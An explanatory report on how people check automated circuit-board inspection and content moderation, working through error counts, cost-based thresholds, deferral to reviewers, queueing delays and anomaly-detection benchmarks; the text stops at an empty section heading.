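# Human Oversight of Automated Quality Inspection and Content Moderation

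## How automated inspection and moderation work, and where people check them

Automated quality inspection uses cameras, sensors and software to decide whether a manufactured product meets its specification. Automated content moderation uses software to decide whether a post or an account on an online platform breaks the platform's rules or the law. Both sort a very large stream of items, most of them acceptable, and pick out a few for rejection, removal or a closer look. People still check some of the results, such as when an operator examines products at a factory bench, a reviewer works through a queue of posts, or a specialist hears an appeal. Which results reach a person determines what kinds of mistake anyone can find.

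The software is usually a classifier, a program that takes an image or text and scores how likely the item is to be defective or against the rules. The company running the system sets a threshold, and the system flags any item that scores above it. Systems differ a good deal in how they handle flagged items.

### One circuit board

One machine prints solder paste on a printed circuit board, another places the components, and an oven melts the paste into joints. The board then passes under the camera of an automated optical inspection machine. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes the next steps. Software takes physical measurements from the image, such as how far a component has shifted or rotated, and compares them with limits that a test engineer has chosen. A joint outside the limits is flagged, and its board goes to a manual inspection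 station. Every other board goes straight to the next production step.

Some newer machines use a neural network instead of hand-set limits. *DVQI* (2023) describes one such system for inspecting electronics, with error rates of 1.7% for "overkill" (good items flagged) and 3.7% for "escapes" (defects passed).

At the station, a verification operator reviews suspected faults on a screen. According to Kokott (2017), writing for an equipment maker in *Verification of Inspection Results*, the screen can show an image of the suspected fault, angled views of the same part, and a picture of a good board for comparison. A skilled operator can usually decide without picking up the board, and the main task is often to dismiss false alarms. Boards that the operator clears rejoin the line, while those with confirmed defects go to repair or scrap.

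Some factories add a second human check. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (Rao, Heidary and Williams, 2023) analyses records from a production line where the first operator upheld only about 4% of the machine's flags. A second operator then examined everything the first had called bad under a microscope and marked it either "False Scrap" or "Not Possible to Repair". This second check cleared nearly 20% of the flags the first operator had upheld.

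Because there are so many flags to dismiss, manufacturers have a reason to automate that step too. Pfab and Rothering study a second model that sits between the inspection machine and the operator and passes boards it scores as false alarms. Their target is for the model to spare the operator at least 40% of the wrongly flagged items while letting through no more than 1% of the real defects. That 1% is a share of the defects the inspection machine flagged, so it excludes any the machine missed.

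### One post

When a user uploads a picture with a caption, the platform can first compare the picture with a bank of images already known to break the rules. It does this with a hash, a string of digits that software computes from a file to serve as its fingerprint. Wiggin's *Ofcom publishes discussion paper on perceptual hashing technology*, a law firm's summary of work by the British communications regulator, distinguishes cryptographic hashes, which identify exact copies, from perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the picture has changed only a little. Software can therefore count the positions at which two perceptual hashes differ and declare a match below some limit. With PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook released, two unrelated images differ on average in 128 of 256 positions, and its developers treat a difference of 30 or less as a confident match.

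Like any threshold, that limit can be too loose or too strict. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives an example with three images. The first carries a false health headline, the second is a screenshot of the first with a menu bar added, and the third looks almost the same but has two words changed, which makes the headline true. Loose matching would remove the corrected version, and strict matching would leave the screenshot up. Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice*, a provider may take matched material down at once if it has enough assurance in the technology, and should otherwise send it for review.

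A picture that matches nothing in the bank goes to classifiers. At Meta, one model predicts whether the post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system uses the prediction to choose whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people, or send it to a reviewer. Platforms often set more than one confidence threshold. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate speech classifiers that send a post to a reviewer at lower confidence and remove it automatically only at very high confidence. Posts below both thresholds stay up unless somebody reports them.

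Meta ranks posts in its review queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast people are sharing the post and how likely it is to break a rule. If a reviewer upholds the flag, the platform removes the post, limits its reach or suspends the account, and the user can appeal.

Language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, now work at several points along this route. They can take a platform's written policy as input and return a verdict with reasons. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, note that running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so platforms tend to reserve them for sarcasm, coded language and other cases that smaller classifiers handle badly. The radio station WYSU (2025) reported that Meta was also using them to take posts out of the human review queue when it was "highly confident"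 that they broke no rule, the same job as the second model on the circuit board line. By mid-2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had replaced half of Meta's requests for human review, and the company planned for them to take nine tasks in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still make some decisions, including the final one on appeals against disabled accounts.

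### Counting the mistakes

Both settings produce the same two errors. A false alarm is an acceptable item that gets a flag, and a miss is a defective or violating item that does not. Take 1,000 items, boards or posts, of which 10 are really bad:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective or violating | 9 | 1 (miss) | 10 |
| Acceptable | 99 (false alarms) | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

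Prevalence is the share of all items that are bad before any check, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of bad items that the classifier flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good items that it flags, here 99 of 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 9 of 108, or about 8%. Precision is low even though the classifier is right about 90% of both good and bad items, because good items far outnumber bad ones. Raising the threshold reduces the number of items flagged, which generally means fewer false alarms and more misses.

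In factory documents, "false call rate" can mean either of two quantities in the table above. *Continuous Improvement Strategies for Automated X-ray Inspection*, a 2002 trade conference paper by Mendez, Shirley and Verma, divides the wrongly rejected solder joints by all good joints, which gives 10% for the table. Other documents use the term for the share of flags that are wrong, which gives 92%. Siemens' *Using AOI false call reduction software increases first pass yield*, a vendor's account of one of its own factories, uses this second definition. It reports that 60% of boards passed inspection and that 97.5% of the remaining 40% were false calls. Out of 100 boards, the machines therefore flagged 40, of which 39 were good and one was bad. If they missed no bad boards, they flagged 39 of 99 good ones, a false-alarm rate of about 39%. Both 97.5% and 39% are accurate, but the 97.5% can't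 be usefully compared with another plant's 0.1% if that plant uses the first definition.

The unit of a false-alarm rate also matters, because a low rate per joint can mean many false alarms per board. Mendez and colleagues report that engineers cut the rate from 0.18% to 0.06% per joint on a board type with 20,744 joints, which still leaves about twelve false alarms per board.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are also ambiguous. In *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (2023), a positive is a defective item. In the table of *A Novel Strategy for Improving Robustness in Computer Vision Manufacturing Defect Detection* (2023), a positive is a good item, so a false positive is a defective part that passed inspection. The text of the same paper, however, uses "false positive" for good parts that need a manual check. The terms "false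 alarm" and "miss" avoid this confusion.

### Where a person can stand

A person can check every item, only flagged items, only items the classifier is uncertain about, a random sample, or only decisions that somebody appeals. With the numbers above, each choice lets the person catch different errors.

| Who or what the person checks | Items to check | False alarms within reach | Misses within reach |
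|---|---|---|---|
| Every item | 1,000 | 99 | 1 |
| Flagged items | 108 | 99 | 0 |
| Uncertain items | Those scoring near the threshold | Some | Perhaps the 1 |
| Random tenth of all items | 100 | About 10 | 0.1 on average |
| Appeals | However many people contest | Those contested | 0, unless someone may contest a decision to leave an item alone |

The table uses "within reach" rather than a stronger term because people also make mistakes. Checking everything by hand is the most expensive arrangement, and it still lets defects through. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Smart Quality Inspection for Manufacturing* (Sundaram and Zeid, 2023) cites a Sandia National Laboratories study in which human inspectors correctly rejected 85% of defective precision parts, against an industry average of 80%.

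Factory operators normally check only the items that the machine flags, so they cannot find the defects it misses. *Data of automated optical inspection of surface-mounted technology electronic production* (Pfab, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) presents 132 days of results from one Siemens line. Operators confirmed 4,622 of 440,274 flagged solder spots as real defects, so about 99% of the flags were wrong. Nobody can calculate recall from these data because they contain nothing about the spots that the machine passed.

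In deferral, a system sends only its uncertain cases to a reviewer, who can catch both false positives and false negatives, but only near the decision threshold. If the classifier scores a post as almost certainly hateful, the system removes it without review, even if the post is a news report quoting hate speech. Deferral therefore works well only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match how often it is right.

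Random sampling corrects few mistakes directly, but a sample that includes unflagged items is the only practical way to estimate how much the classifier misses. At a prevalence of 1%, the sample has to be large. In the example, checking a random tenth of the items would find the single miss only one time in ten. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) reports a compromise used to inspect sensors for a particle detector. The inspector receives every image that the software flagged, plus 10% of the images it classified as normal. The extra images help to catch misses and guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An inspector who received only flagged images would gradually become more inclined to approve every flag. A sample drawn only from flagged items is much less useful. Under the Ofcom draft, people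 review "an appropriate proportion" of detected content, which can measure false alarms among the matches but not what the matching failed to detect.

Appeals can reveal wrongful removals because the person affected may know that the photograph is of their own child or that the insult was a joke between friends. But this only works when that person appeals. The closest equivalent in manufacturing is the customer return, which reveals the opposite error, a defective product that passed inspection. Returns can't reveal good boards that were scrapped, because those boards never reach a customer.

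### Where the comparison breaks down

In a factory, a further test can usually settle a disagreement about a defect. An engineer can measure a solder joint, examine it under a microscope or run a current through it. This advantage is smaller than it looks. Mendez and colleagues point out that a joint with too little solder may still conduct and so pass an electrical test, and that later production steps can cause damage that looks like a defect the inspection missed. In the Siemens data, each label relies on the judgement of one operator at a time, and the error rate is unknown.

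No instrument can measure whether a post is bullying. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, that judgement often depends on the relationship between the people involved, which the post itself may not reveal. Kath and colleagues cite research in which human annotators reached only moderate agreement on whether implicitly toxic statements were harmful. A reviewer who overrules a classifier may therefore be correcting an error or interpreting the rule differently, and any error rate for moderation depends on whose interpretation is treated as correct. Spam and exact copies of known illegal images are easier to judge. Moderation also has to keep up with changes in platform policies and slang, and with users who deliberately alter their posts to get past the software. Factory inspection has to keep up with new components and adjusted limits, but not with defects that adapt to avoid detection.

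The errors also harm different people in factories and on platforms. A factory's false alarms mostly hurt the factory itself, by wasting operators' time and good boards, so it has a reason to look for them. They can also affect customers, because needless repairs weaken good joints, as Mendez and colleagues warn. Missed defects harm buyers, who never saw the inspection and may learn of the defect only when the product fails. On a platform, a false alarm harms a user, who may lose a post, or an account with years of messages and perhaps a livelihood attached. A miss harms someone else, such as a person whose intimate pictures stay online and who may not even have an account from which to complain. A suspect board can also wait until someone has time to check it, while a post that stays up pending review continues to be read.

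## What calculation shows about error rates, thresholds and review workload

Before any experiment, arithmetic can show roughly how many flags a classifier will produce, how many will be right and how many people are needed to check them. It can also show which items are worth a person's time. The inputs in this section are illustrative unless the text cites a source, and readers can substitute real figures if they have them.

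### Counting flags for boards and posts

Suppose a factory makes 1,000,000 circuit boards, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are defective. Its inspection machine has a recall of 99%, so it flags 990 of the defective boards and misses 10. Its false-alarm rate is 2%, so it also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 good boards. Of the 20,970 boards it flags, only 990, or 4.7%, are defective.

An operator then checks the flags and wrongly clears 10% of the true defects among them. Those 99 boards join the 10 that the machine missed, so 109 defective boards leave the factory, about nine in ten of which the machine had flagged. Halving the machine's misses would prevent only four or five of these escapes, while halving the operator's error rate would prevent about fifty.

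Precision is low because defects are rare. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that any board is defective (1 to 999) multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate (99/2, or 49.5), which gives about 1 to 20. If the factory improves its soldering until only 0.01% of boards are defective, the machine still raises about 20,000 false alarms but catches only 99 defects. Precision drops to 0.5%, so the operator sees one real defect in every 200 flags or so.

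Suppose users upload 100 million posts to the platform in a day and 0.5% of them break the rules. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

| | Boards | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Defective or violating | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 990 | 450,000 |
| Of these, missed | 10 | 50,000 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 497,500 |
| Total flags | 20,970 | 947,500 |
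| Precision | 4.7% | 47.5% |

The classifier for posts has lower recall than the machine but ten times the precision, because violations are five times as common as defects and its false-alarm rate is a quarter as high. At 30 seconds per flag, reviewing the day's flags takes about 7,900 hours, or about 1,130 reviewers working seven hours each. Halving the false-alarm rate would cut the team to about 830. Raising recall from 90% to 95% without extra false alarms would require only about 30 more reviewers, so the size of the team depends mostly on false alarms.

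Reviewing every post is not feasible, since the 100 million posts would take about 119,000 reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If all 15,000 worked seven hours every day at 30 seconds a post, they would review about 0.6% of the posts.

Human errors also have a different effect here. Reviewers who wrongly clear 10% of the true violations they review add 45,000 misses to the classifier's 50,000, so training reviewers and improving the classifier offer similar gains. Without any reviewers, the platform would wrongly remove 497,500 posts a day.

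### Setting the threshold by cost

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that an item is defective, C_FP the cost of rejecting a good item and C_FN the cost of passing a bad one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Rejecting the item costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, because it's a mistake only if the item is good. Passing it costs p × C_FN. Rejecting is cheaper when

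p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

This is the two-class case of choosing whichever decision has the lowest expected cost, the rule set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). If a wrongly scrapped board costs 1 and an escaped defect costs 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the factory should scrap a board that is 97% likely to be fine. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

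Software often uses a default threshold of 50%, which is right only when the two kinds of error are equally harmful. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the documentation of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes this default as "most likely not optimal for the task at hand".

A single threshold may not suit every item, either. In Elkan's banking example, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the size of the payment. A cracked joint matters more in a brake controller than in a toy, and an insult does more harm in front of a million people than in front of ten. These losses needn't be measured in money, but somebody has to put them on one scale, and a company will naturally count the ones it bears itself. If a platform leaves out what a banned user loses, it will calculate a threshold that is too low for that user, and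 if it leaves out what the victim of a missed post suffers, the threshold will be too high.

The rule also works only if p is the probability in the actual stream of items. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of good and bad examples, because bad ones are scarce. Suppose such a classifier gives a board a 90% chance of being defective, which is odds of 9 to 1 when the starting odds are 1 to 1. On a line where the starting odds are 1 to 999, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or about 0.9%. That's below the 2% threshold, so the factory should pass the board. Elkan proves the general correction, which holds only if good and bad boards each look the same on the line as they did in training, and drift can change how they look.

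### Which items a person should see

A reviewer is a third option, with a price of its own. Keep the costs of 1 for a false rejection and 50 for a miss, let a review cost 0.2, and suppose at first that the reviewer never makes a mistake. The expected costs for one item are:

- pass it: 50p
- reject it: 1 − p
- send it to the reviewer: 0.2

Review is cheaper than passing when 50p is more than 0.2, which means p is above 0.4%. It's cheaper than rejecting when 1 − p is more than 0.2, which means p is below 80%. The reviewer should see every item between those two thresholds.

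*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the classic version of this calculation, Chow's rule, in which both kinds of error carry a penalty of 1. If review carries a penalty of 0.2, the rule refers an item to a reviewer when the probability that it is defective or breaks the rules is between 20% and 80%. Raising the penalty for a miss to 50 lowers the bottom of that range to 0.4% and leaves the top at 80%.

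Now let the reviewer miss 10% of defects, while still never rejecting a good item. A review then costs 0.2 plus 10% of 50p, or 0.2 + 5p. It beats passing when 45p is more than 0.2, so above about 0.44%. It beats rejecting when 6p is less than 0.8, so below about 13%. The same steps give the band for other miss rates:

| Share of defects the reviewer misses | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
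| 0% | 0.40% | 80% |
| 5% | 0.42% | 23% |
| 10% | 0.44% | 13% |
| 20% | 0.50% | 7% |

The upper limit falls sharply while the lower one hardly moves, because the alternative to review is different at each end. At the lower end, the alternative is to pass the item, which misses every defect, so a reviewer who catches 90% of defects is nearly as useful as one who catches them all. At the upper end, the alternative is to reject the item, which misses no defects. For a board with a 50% chance of being defective, rejection costs 0.5 on average and a perfect review costs 0.2, but a review by the fallible operator costs 2.7. Most of that comes from the 5% chance that the board is defective and the operator passes it, at a cost of 50.

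Human inspectors in the Sandia study missed 15% of defects. At that miss rate, the upper limit would be about 9%. A reviewer who also rejects some good items is even less useful.

The fifty-to-one cost ratio explains the seemingly odd result that a board 80% likely to be good should be scrapped without human review. If missing a violating post does only twice as much harm as a wrongful removal, a perfect reviewer should see posts with a 10% to 80% chance of being violations, and a reviewer who misses 10% of violations should see those with an 11% to 67% chance. An organisation that dislikes automatic rejection can instead send suspicious items to a better check, such as a microscope or a specialist.

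With the original costs, passing all million boards costs 50,000, and scrapping every flagged board costs 20,480, mostly for good boards thrown away. Having the fallible operator check only the flagged boards costs 9,644. Having the same operator check every board costs 205,000, of which 200,000 is for the reviews. Checking only the flagged boards is sensible here despite the 99 extra escapes, and scrapping the most suspicious ones without review would cost even less.

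These calculations assume that the probabilities are accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) considers the rule inappropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data. The 2020 paper on Chow's rule partly answers these objections, since the rule depends only on which side of each limit an item's probability falls. With an upper limit of 80%, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. The lower limit is harder to apply because a classifier would have to distinguish a board at 0.3% from one at 0.5%, and measured calibration is seldom that precise.

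### Deferral when reviewers are busy

Using the band means assuming that a reviewer is equally good at every item. Research on learning to defer drops this assumption. Developers train a classifier along with a second rule, the rejector, which assigns each item to the classifier or a person. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of such systems, gives the goal as minimizing the total loss from the classifier's decisions on the items it keeps and the person's decisions on the rest. To learn the rule, developers compare reviewers' past decisions with the correct answers.

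Suppose the classifier has a 40% chance of being wrong about each of two posts. Reviewers misjudge 5% of posts like the first. The second is in a dialect few of them know, and they misjudge 45% of posts like it. The rejector should send reviewers only the first post, even though the classifier's uncertainty is the same for both.

According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of this research pairs one model with one person and learns the rule from a fixed set of old decisions. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, object to the usual assumption that each review has a fixed cost. A company with a fixed team can't add review capacity whenever it likes, and each item it sends to the team delays all the items behind it, so the actual cost of a review depends on the length of the queue.

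Waiting time rises very steeply as reviewers approach full load. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard queueing formula to people who review AI output. With random arrivals, the average wait is the product of three quantities:

- ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewers' time that the work fills
- a factor that grows with the variation in review times
- the average review time

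If one operator takes an average of ten seconds per flag, with a standard deviation of ten seconds, the average wait is 10 seconds at 50% load, 90 seconds at 90% load and more than 16 minutes at 99% load.

Variation in task time can also cancel out the benefit of a lower average. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes one hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, plus an occasional long repair when an error gets through, for an average of 0.85 hours. Tasks still wait longer in the AI-assisted queue than in the manual one until the arrival rate reaches about 76% of what the manual team can handle.

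A large team smooths out random arrivals, but not surges. The 1,130 reviewers in the earlier example can handle 949,200 posts a day, barely more than the 947,500 that the classifier flags. If a news event raises flags by 20% for one day, about 188,000 posts are left over, and clearing them with the spare capacity of 1,700 a day takes 110 days. With 10% more reviewers, the backlog from the same surge clears the next day. Small specialist teams, such as those for a rare language, behave more like the single operator.

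The review band can account for the queue if the price of a review includes the delay it causes to others. When a backlog raises that price from 0.2 to 0.5, the band for a perfect reviewer shrinks from 0.4%–80% to 1%–50%. For the reviewer who misses 10% of defects, it becomes 1.1%–8.3%. Bartolucci and Vivo similarly find that when people decide for themselves what to examine, it's rational for them to raise the level of risk at which they check if they're under pressure. In one of their numerical examples, riskier work clogs the queue and raises that level from about 11% to 33%, so more doubtful items go unchecked just when there are more of them. Their model also allows for errors that no amount of extra review time would catch.

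Lykouris and Weng turn the trade-off into a rule for choosing which posts to review. The platform estimates the expected harm from relying on the classifier's decision for as long as people are likely to view the post. It sends the post to review if a weighted version of that harm exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. The post's lifetime matters because a review prevents no harm once people have stopped viewing the post. A platform could have enough reviewers over a month and still review no post in time if the reviewers are unavailable while people are viewing the posts.

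Lykouris and Weng tested the rule in a simulation with 500,000 time steps and two types of post. The number of reviewers dropped from nine to two for a fifth of the time. The losses under their rule stayed close to those of a benchmark that had the same staffing limits but could review posts without delay. Policies that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to changes in arrivals and staffing.

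In a second simulation, the system learned only from posts that people had reviewed, so it could not learn about the types of post it never sent them. One version of the rule concentrated reviews on a type of post that was harmful half the time and stayed visible for long. It never sent any posts of another type that was harmful 95% of the time, so the system never learned to remove them. Lykouris and Weng solved this by reserving a place in the queue for posts whose labels would help the classifier learn. The random samples of unflagged items described earlier serve a similar purpose. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses the same problem for language models, where human answers arrive late and only for the cases that the system deferred.

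Wang and Rachev add drift. In their model, the system refers an item for review when the expected cost of an automatic error exceeds the review fee plus the cost of the added delay. A longer queue always raises the threshold for review. Drift tends to lower the threshold because the classifier is making more mistakes, and to raise it because the queue is about to get longer. The threshold falls during drift only if the first effect is larger, which they have to assume.

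In the paper's simulation of a moderation team, the average cost was 58.4 with the best fixed threshold, 27.0 with one that responded to the queue and 26.1 with one that also responded to drift. Most of the reduction therefore came from responding to the queue. The paper reports a 55% reduction relative to the fixed threshold, but the reduction relative to the queue-aware one is only about 3.5%. Detecting drift did cut the rate of severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%. These results call for some caution because the paper gives the capacity of five reviewers at 1.2 tasks a minute as 7.5 tasks a minute, when it should be 6. It also attributes "massive queues" to the fixed threshold, although its own results show that the fixed threshold had the shortest queue of the three.

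Wang and Rachev's most practical result doesn't depend on the simulation. If the items that safety rules require a person to see arrive faster, on average, than the team can review them, no threshold can stop the queue from growing. Suppose the platform has to review all 947,500 flags a day but employs only 1,000 reviewers. The queue then grows by 107,500 posts a day. The platform can hire more reviewers, accept fewer posts or let the classifier decide cases it had promised a person would review.

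Both models assume that reviewers never make mistakes, so they leave out the effect that shrank the band from 80% to 13%. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models a reviewer whose accuracy improves with practice at first and then declines with fatigue, so each case the system sends affects how well the reviewer handles the next one.

### When two checks are better than one

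In the board example, the factory rejects a board only if the machine flags it and the operator agrees, so a mistake by either one lets a defect through. The machine misses 1% of defects and the operator misses 10% of those flagged, so the chance of catching a defect is 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1%, and 109 of every 1,000 defects escape. Multiplying the two miss rates would give the wrong answer of one escape per 1,000.

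The miss rates of two checks can multiply only if the second check also covers the items that the first one passed, and if either check alone can reject an item. False alarms then add up. Two independent checks with a 2% false-alarm rate each would together reject almost 4% of good items.

Multiplying two checks' overall miss rates gives the chance that both miss a defect only if their errors are independent. In general, that chance is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second check's miss rate on the defects the first one missed. This second rate equals the second check's overall miss rate if the errors are independent, but it will be much higher if the defects the first check misses are hard for any check to catch.

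Suppose that 900 of 1,000 defects are visible and 100 are hidden under a component. Two checks each miss 2% of the visible defects and 82% of the hidden ones, so each misses 18 + 82 = 100 defects, or 10% overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives an expected miss rate of 1% for the pair. But together they miss 2% × 2% of the visible defects, which is less than one, and 82% × 82% of the hidden ones, which is about 67. The combined miss rate is 6.8%, nearly seven times the expected 1%, because both checks tend to miss the same defects even though neither influences the other.

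An operator at a screen has this problem because the picture may come from the same camera the machine used. A language model trained on reviewers' past decisions can likewise miss what those reviewers tended to miss. Showing a person the machine's verdict makes the person's judgment depend more directly on the machine's. A second check adds most when it draws on different evidence, such as an X-ray of the joint or the conversation around a post. To find out how much it adds, a factory can run the same known defects through both checks separately and count how many get past both.

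### How many known defects a test needs

Suppose a supplier claims that its machine misses fewer than 0.1% of defects, and the factory tests it on known defective boards. If the true miss rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no misses in n boards would be 0.999ⁿ. That is about 37% for 1,000 boards, so a perfect score on that many is weak evidence for the claim. The chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 boards. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n trials without a failure, one can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

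The 3,000 boards must all be defective, because good boards provide no information about misses. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a factory would have to examine about 3 million boards to find that many, using a method more reliable than the machine under test. If the machine misses one of them, the factory needs about 4,700 defective boards in total, with no further misses. The factory could make faulty boards on purpose, but the result would then apply only to deliberate faults, which may be easier to see than real ones. Three thousand defective boards from a single bad batch of solder paste also provide much weaker evidence than 3,000 unrelated defects.

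Defects are more common on the platform, so its evaluators would need to label only about 600,000 randomly chosen posts to find 3,000 violations. At 30 seconds each, this would take 5,000 hours, and the labels would still depend on how each reviewer interprets the rules.

Checking what the machine passed takes even larger samples. In the board example, 979,030 boards get no flag and 10 of them are defective. If an inspector examines 3,000 of these and finds no defects, the rule of three shows only that fewer than 0.1% of the unflagged boards are defective, which could mean up to 979 misses. Since the machine caught 990 defects, its recall could be as low as about 50%, judging from this sample alone. Posts are easier to audit because about one unflagged post in 2,000 breaks the rules. A random sample of 100,000 would contain around 50 violations, enough to estimate the number of misses to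 within about 30%.

### Which inputs are seldom known

A company knows how many items its classifier checks, how many it flags, and how many of those flags its reviewers uphold. If the reviewers are reliable, these counts give the classifier's precision and, because nearly all items are acceptable, a good estimate of its false-alarm rate. The Siemens records described earlier contain only these counts.

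Prevalence and recall are harder to estimate because both depend on the defects that nobody flagged. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow's rule requires knowing the prevalence of each class and the probability for each item, and that both are usually unknown in real problems. Prevalence also changes, for example when a factory uses a new component supplier or during an election campaign, so last quarter's estimate may be badly out of date.

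The cost of a miss may be the least certain input. A factory knows what a scrapped board costs, but an escaped defect may cost nothing or lead to a recall. The review band depends heavily on this cost. For the reviewer who misses 10% of defects, raising the miss cost from 10 to 500 moves the band from about 2–40% to 0.04–1.6%, and anything above that range is scrapped without review. Platforms also have no obvious price for a wrongful removal.

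The operator's own miss rate usually goes unmeasured because nobody rechecks the boards an operator has cleared. In the first example, operator misses account for 99 of the 109 escapes. A factory can measure this rate cheaply by slipping boards with known defects into the operator's queue and counting how many are passed as good.

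## What benchmark tests show about the classifiers

The calculations above used assumed recall and false-alarm rates. Researchers estimate these rates with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of items that people have labelled. Because every item is labelled, researchers can count both misses and false alarms, which they can seldom do from a factory's or platform's own records.

### Learning from good parts alone

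Production lines make few defective parts, so many inspection systems learn only from good ones. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2022) describes the usual test of these anomaly detectors, in which the training images show only good parts and the test images show both good and defective ones.

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) summarises the main methods. PatchCore uses an existing image-recognition network to turn each small patch of a good image into a list of numbers, and stores these lists. It then measures how far each patch in an image of a new part is from the stored ones, and a large distance suggests a defect. PaDiM instead estimates the normal range of variation at each position in the image. Either method can catch a kind of defect nobody has seen before, but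 may also flag a harmless smudge because it looks unusual.

The most widely used benchmark, MVTec AD, covers 15 products and materials, such as bottles, screws and leather. *MambaADv2* (2026) lists 3,629 training images and 1,725 test images. According to *Neural-Collapse-guided Task-Free Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026), 1,258 of the images show defects. All of these are in the test set, where they make up 73% of the images.

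Developers usually report a score called AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Recent detectors score close to 100%. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 98.7% for whole images and 98.3% for individual pixels.

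A detector with an AUROC of 98.7% can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores of good and defective parts follow bell curves of equal width. To catch 99% of defects, the detector would have to flag about 21% of good parts. If the factory accepted a false-alarm rate of only 2%, as in the circuit board example, the detector would catch about 86% of defects.

The same detector scored 100% on five of the 15 categories, including bottles. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) lists 83 test images of bottles, 63 of them defective, which leaves 20 good ones. A detector that raises no false alarms on 20 good bottles could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 14%.

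Real-IAD is much larger, with 99,721 good and 51,329 defective images of 30 products. *SwinAD* (2026) describes it as more realistic than MVTec AD because it has subtler defects and more variation in lighting and viewpoint. *NFAD* (2026), however, classes both as benchmarks with fixed imaging conditions, and instead uses photographs of turbine blades to test under changed conditions.

MVTec AD 2 is harder because it tests whether a threshold still works when the lighting changes. *SuperADD* (2026), an entry in a 2026 competition on this benchmark, describes two test sets with hidden answers. One uses the same lighting as the training images, and the other shows the same scenes in a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar lighting. The main score is F1, calculated on the pixels the system marks as defective. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high.

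*RoBiS* (2025) reports a pixel F1 of 51.0% in familiar lighting and 46.5% in mixed lighting. Its F1 for whole images was about 80% in both. The benchmark's public test images include 15 defective and 4 to 12 good images for each product and lighting condition, so labeling every image defective would give an F1 between 71% and 88%. If the hidden test sets have similar proportions, a score of 80% is weak evidence that the system can tell good parts from bad.

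### When the light or the product changes

*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports one detector's results on the public images by lighting condition. Compared with regular lighting, underexposure lowered the AUROC for whole images by 2.6 points in one version of the detector and 4.0 points in another. Overexposure raised it slightly. Another lighting change lowered it by 6.7 points in the first version but 2.5 in the second. The samples are too small to say much about any single condition. When a product has only four good images, its AUROC falls by about 12 points if one of them moves above half the defective images in the ranking.

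Changing products can hurt a detector's performance far more. *Exploring Multimodal Prompts For Unsupervised Continuous Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives results for older detectors that trained on the MVTec AD products one after another. When tested on all 15 products, CFA averaged an AUROC of 62% and CSFlow averaged 54%, barely better than guessing. Both scored above 98% on zippers, but on bottles they scored 31% and 13%, so they usually rated good bottles as more suspicious than defective ones. Training on new products had overwritten what the detectors learned about earlier ones. A factory can avoid this by keeping a separate model for each product, which is how researchers normally run the MVTec AD test.

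*Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) argues that testing with sudden switches between products is unrealistic. An inspection system usually checks one product whose appearance changes gradually as tools wear and material batches vary. *InCLAD* (2026), a newer benchmark for changing production, acknowledges that public datasets only partly reflect such variation.

### Degraded images and inspection video

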